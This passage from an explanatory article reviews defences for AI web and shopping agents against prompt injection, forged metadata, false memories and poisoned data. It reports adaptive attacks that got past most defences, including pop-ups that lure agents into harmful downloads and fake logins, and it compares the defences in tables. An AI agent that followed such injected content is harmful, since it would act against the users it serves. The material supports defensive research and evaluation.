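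Even this might not stop the kettle seller, who wants the agent to use the normal purchase function to buy the wrong item. The planner can't specify the right item in advance because the agent's task is to find it. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for prices. If the checkout request contains only item numbers, the system has to read the total from the screen, where it may mistake attacker-controlled text for the site's price.

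### Testing defences against an attacker who adapts

Many simpler defences try to detect attacks or warn the model about them, without changing the agent's design. Detectors may catch only some kinds of attack. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of 935 injected commands but none of the 108 forged records.

A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks may also fail when attackers adapt to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used automated search and human testers to attack 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past all of them.

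In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to web agents. They built pages with pop-ups that look like ordinary notices but lead to a harmful download, a fake login or an unwanted permission. They tested each defence on 180 pages, running each page three times. In the adaptive test, a language model could first revise each page in up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The browser agent received screenshots and a list of page elements, while the screen agent received only screenshots. Both agents used the small open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

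The table shows how often the agent completed the harmful action for a selection of the defences.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screen agent, fixed | Screen agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which compares actions with the task | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
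| Examples of cautious reasoning in the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Warning from the WASP benchmark | 93.7% | 97.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded in about 92% of runs on each type of agent, averaged over all defences. Most defences did little even against the fixed pages. SnapGuard did well against those pages, but a developer who ran only that test would have greatly overestimated it.

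DeAction gave partial protection but raised many false alarms, interrupting the browser agent in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained the detector WARD-2B on their attack pages, which reduced successful attacks to zero. But the detector then raised alarms on 76.7% of harmless pop-ups shown to the browser agent and 38.9% of those shown to the screen agent.

The adapted pages also worked on two other models, with average success rates between 84% and 95%. These rates cover only pages that had already succeeded against the original agent, so they overstate how often a newly written page would work elsewhere. The results come from relatively small models. Larger models with more training against injections may resist better, but confirming that would require the same adaptive test.

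This benchmark tests defences against deceptive text and buttons, but not against variant A, because it excludes pixel perturbations. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues cite earlier results from *WAInjectBench*, in which detectors largely failed against imperceptible perturbations and attacks without explicit instructions.

The number of attempts also matters for interpreting the injection success rates that developers publish in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Even if the success rate per attempt is low, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows with repeated tries. A rate measured with the developer's external filters on applies only to systems that use those filters.

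Once designs such as CaMeL and CapLite have fixed a plan, no choice of words can add a step to it. An attacker's text may still change the values that the plan uses.

### The defences side by side

An asterisk marks an entry inferred from how the defence works. Entries without an asterisk are based on measurements of similar attacks, since none of these studies tested the kettle variants. "Contains" means the defence limits the damage but does not stop the attack.

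| Defence | A: altered photo | B: injected sentence | C: forged metadata | D: false memory | E: poisoned training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on images | Helps within the trained budget* | No* | No* | No* | No* |
| Randomised smoothing | Very faint changes only* | No* | No* | No* | No* |
| Ranking instructions by source | No* | Strong against fixed attacks | No | Only if a command plants the record* | No* |
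| Marking untrusted text | No* | Strong against one fixed attack | No, unless fields have separate marks* | Only if a command plants the record* | No* |
| Screening training data | No* | No* | No* | No* | Partial* |
| Controlling memory writes | No* | Contains, to one task* | Contains, to one task* | Partial* | No* |
| Least privilege | Contains* | Partial | Partial at best | Contains* | Contains* |
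| User confirmation | Partial* | Partial* | Weak | Partial* | Partial* |
| Detectors and warnings | Weak | Weak against adaptive attacks | Weak | Weak* | No* |
| CaMeL without strict tracking | Plan holds, values can change | Strong against added steps | Partial at best | Depends on whether the planner reads memory* | Plan holds, values can change* |
| CaMeL with strict tracking | Refuses or asks the user* | Strong | Strong | Depends on whether the planner reads memory* | Refuses or asks the user* |
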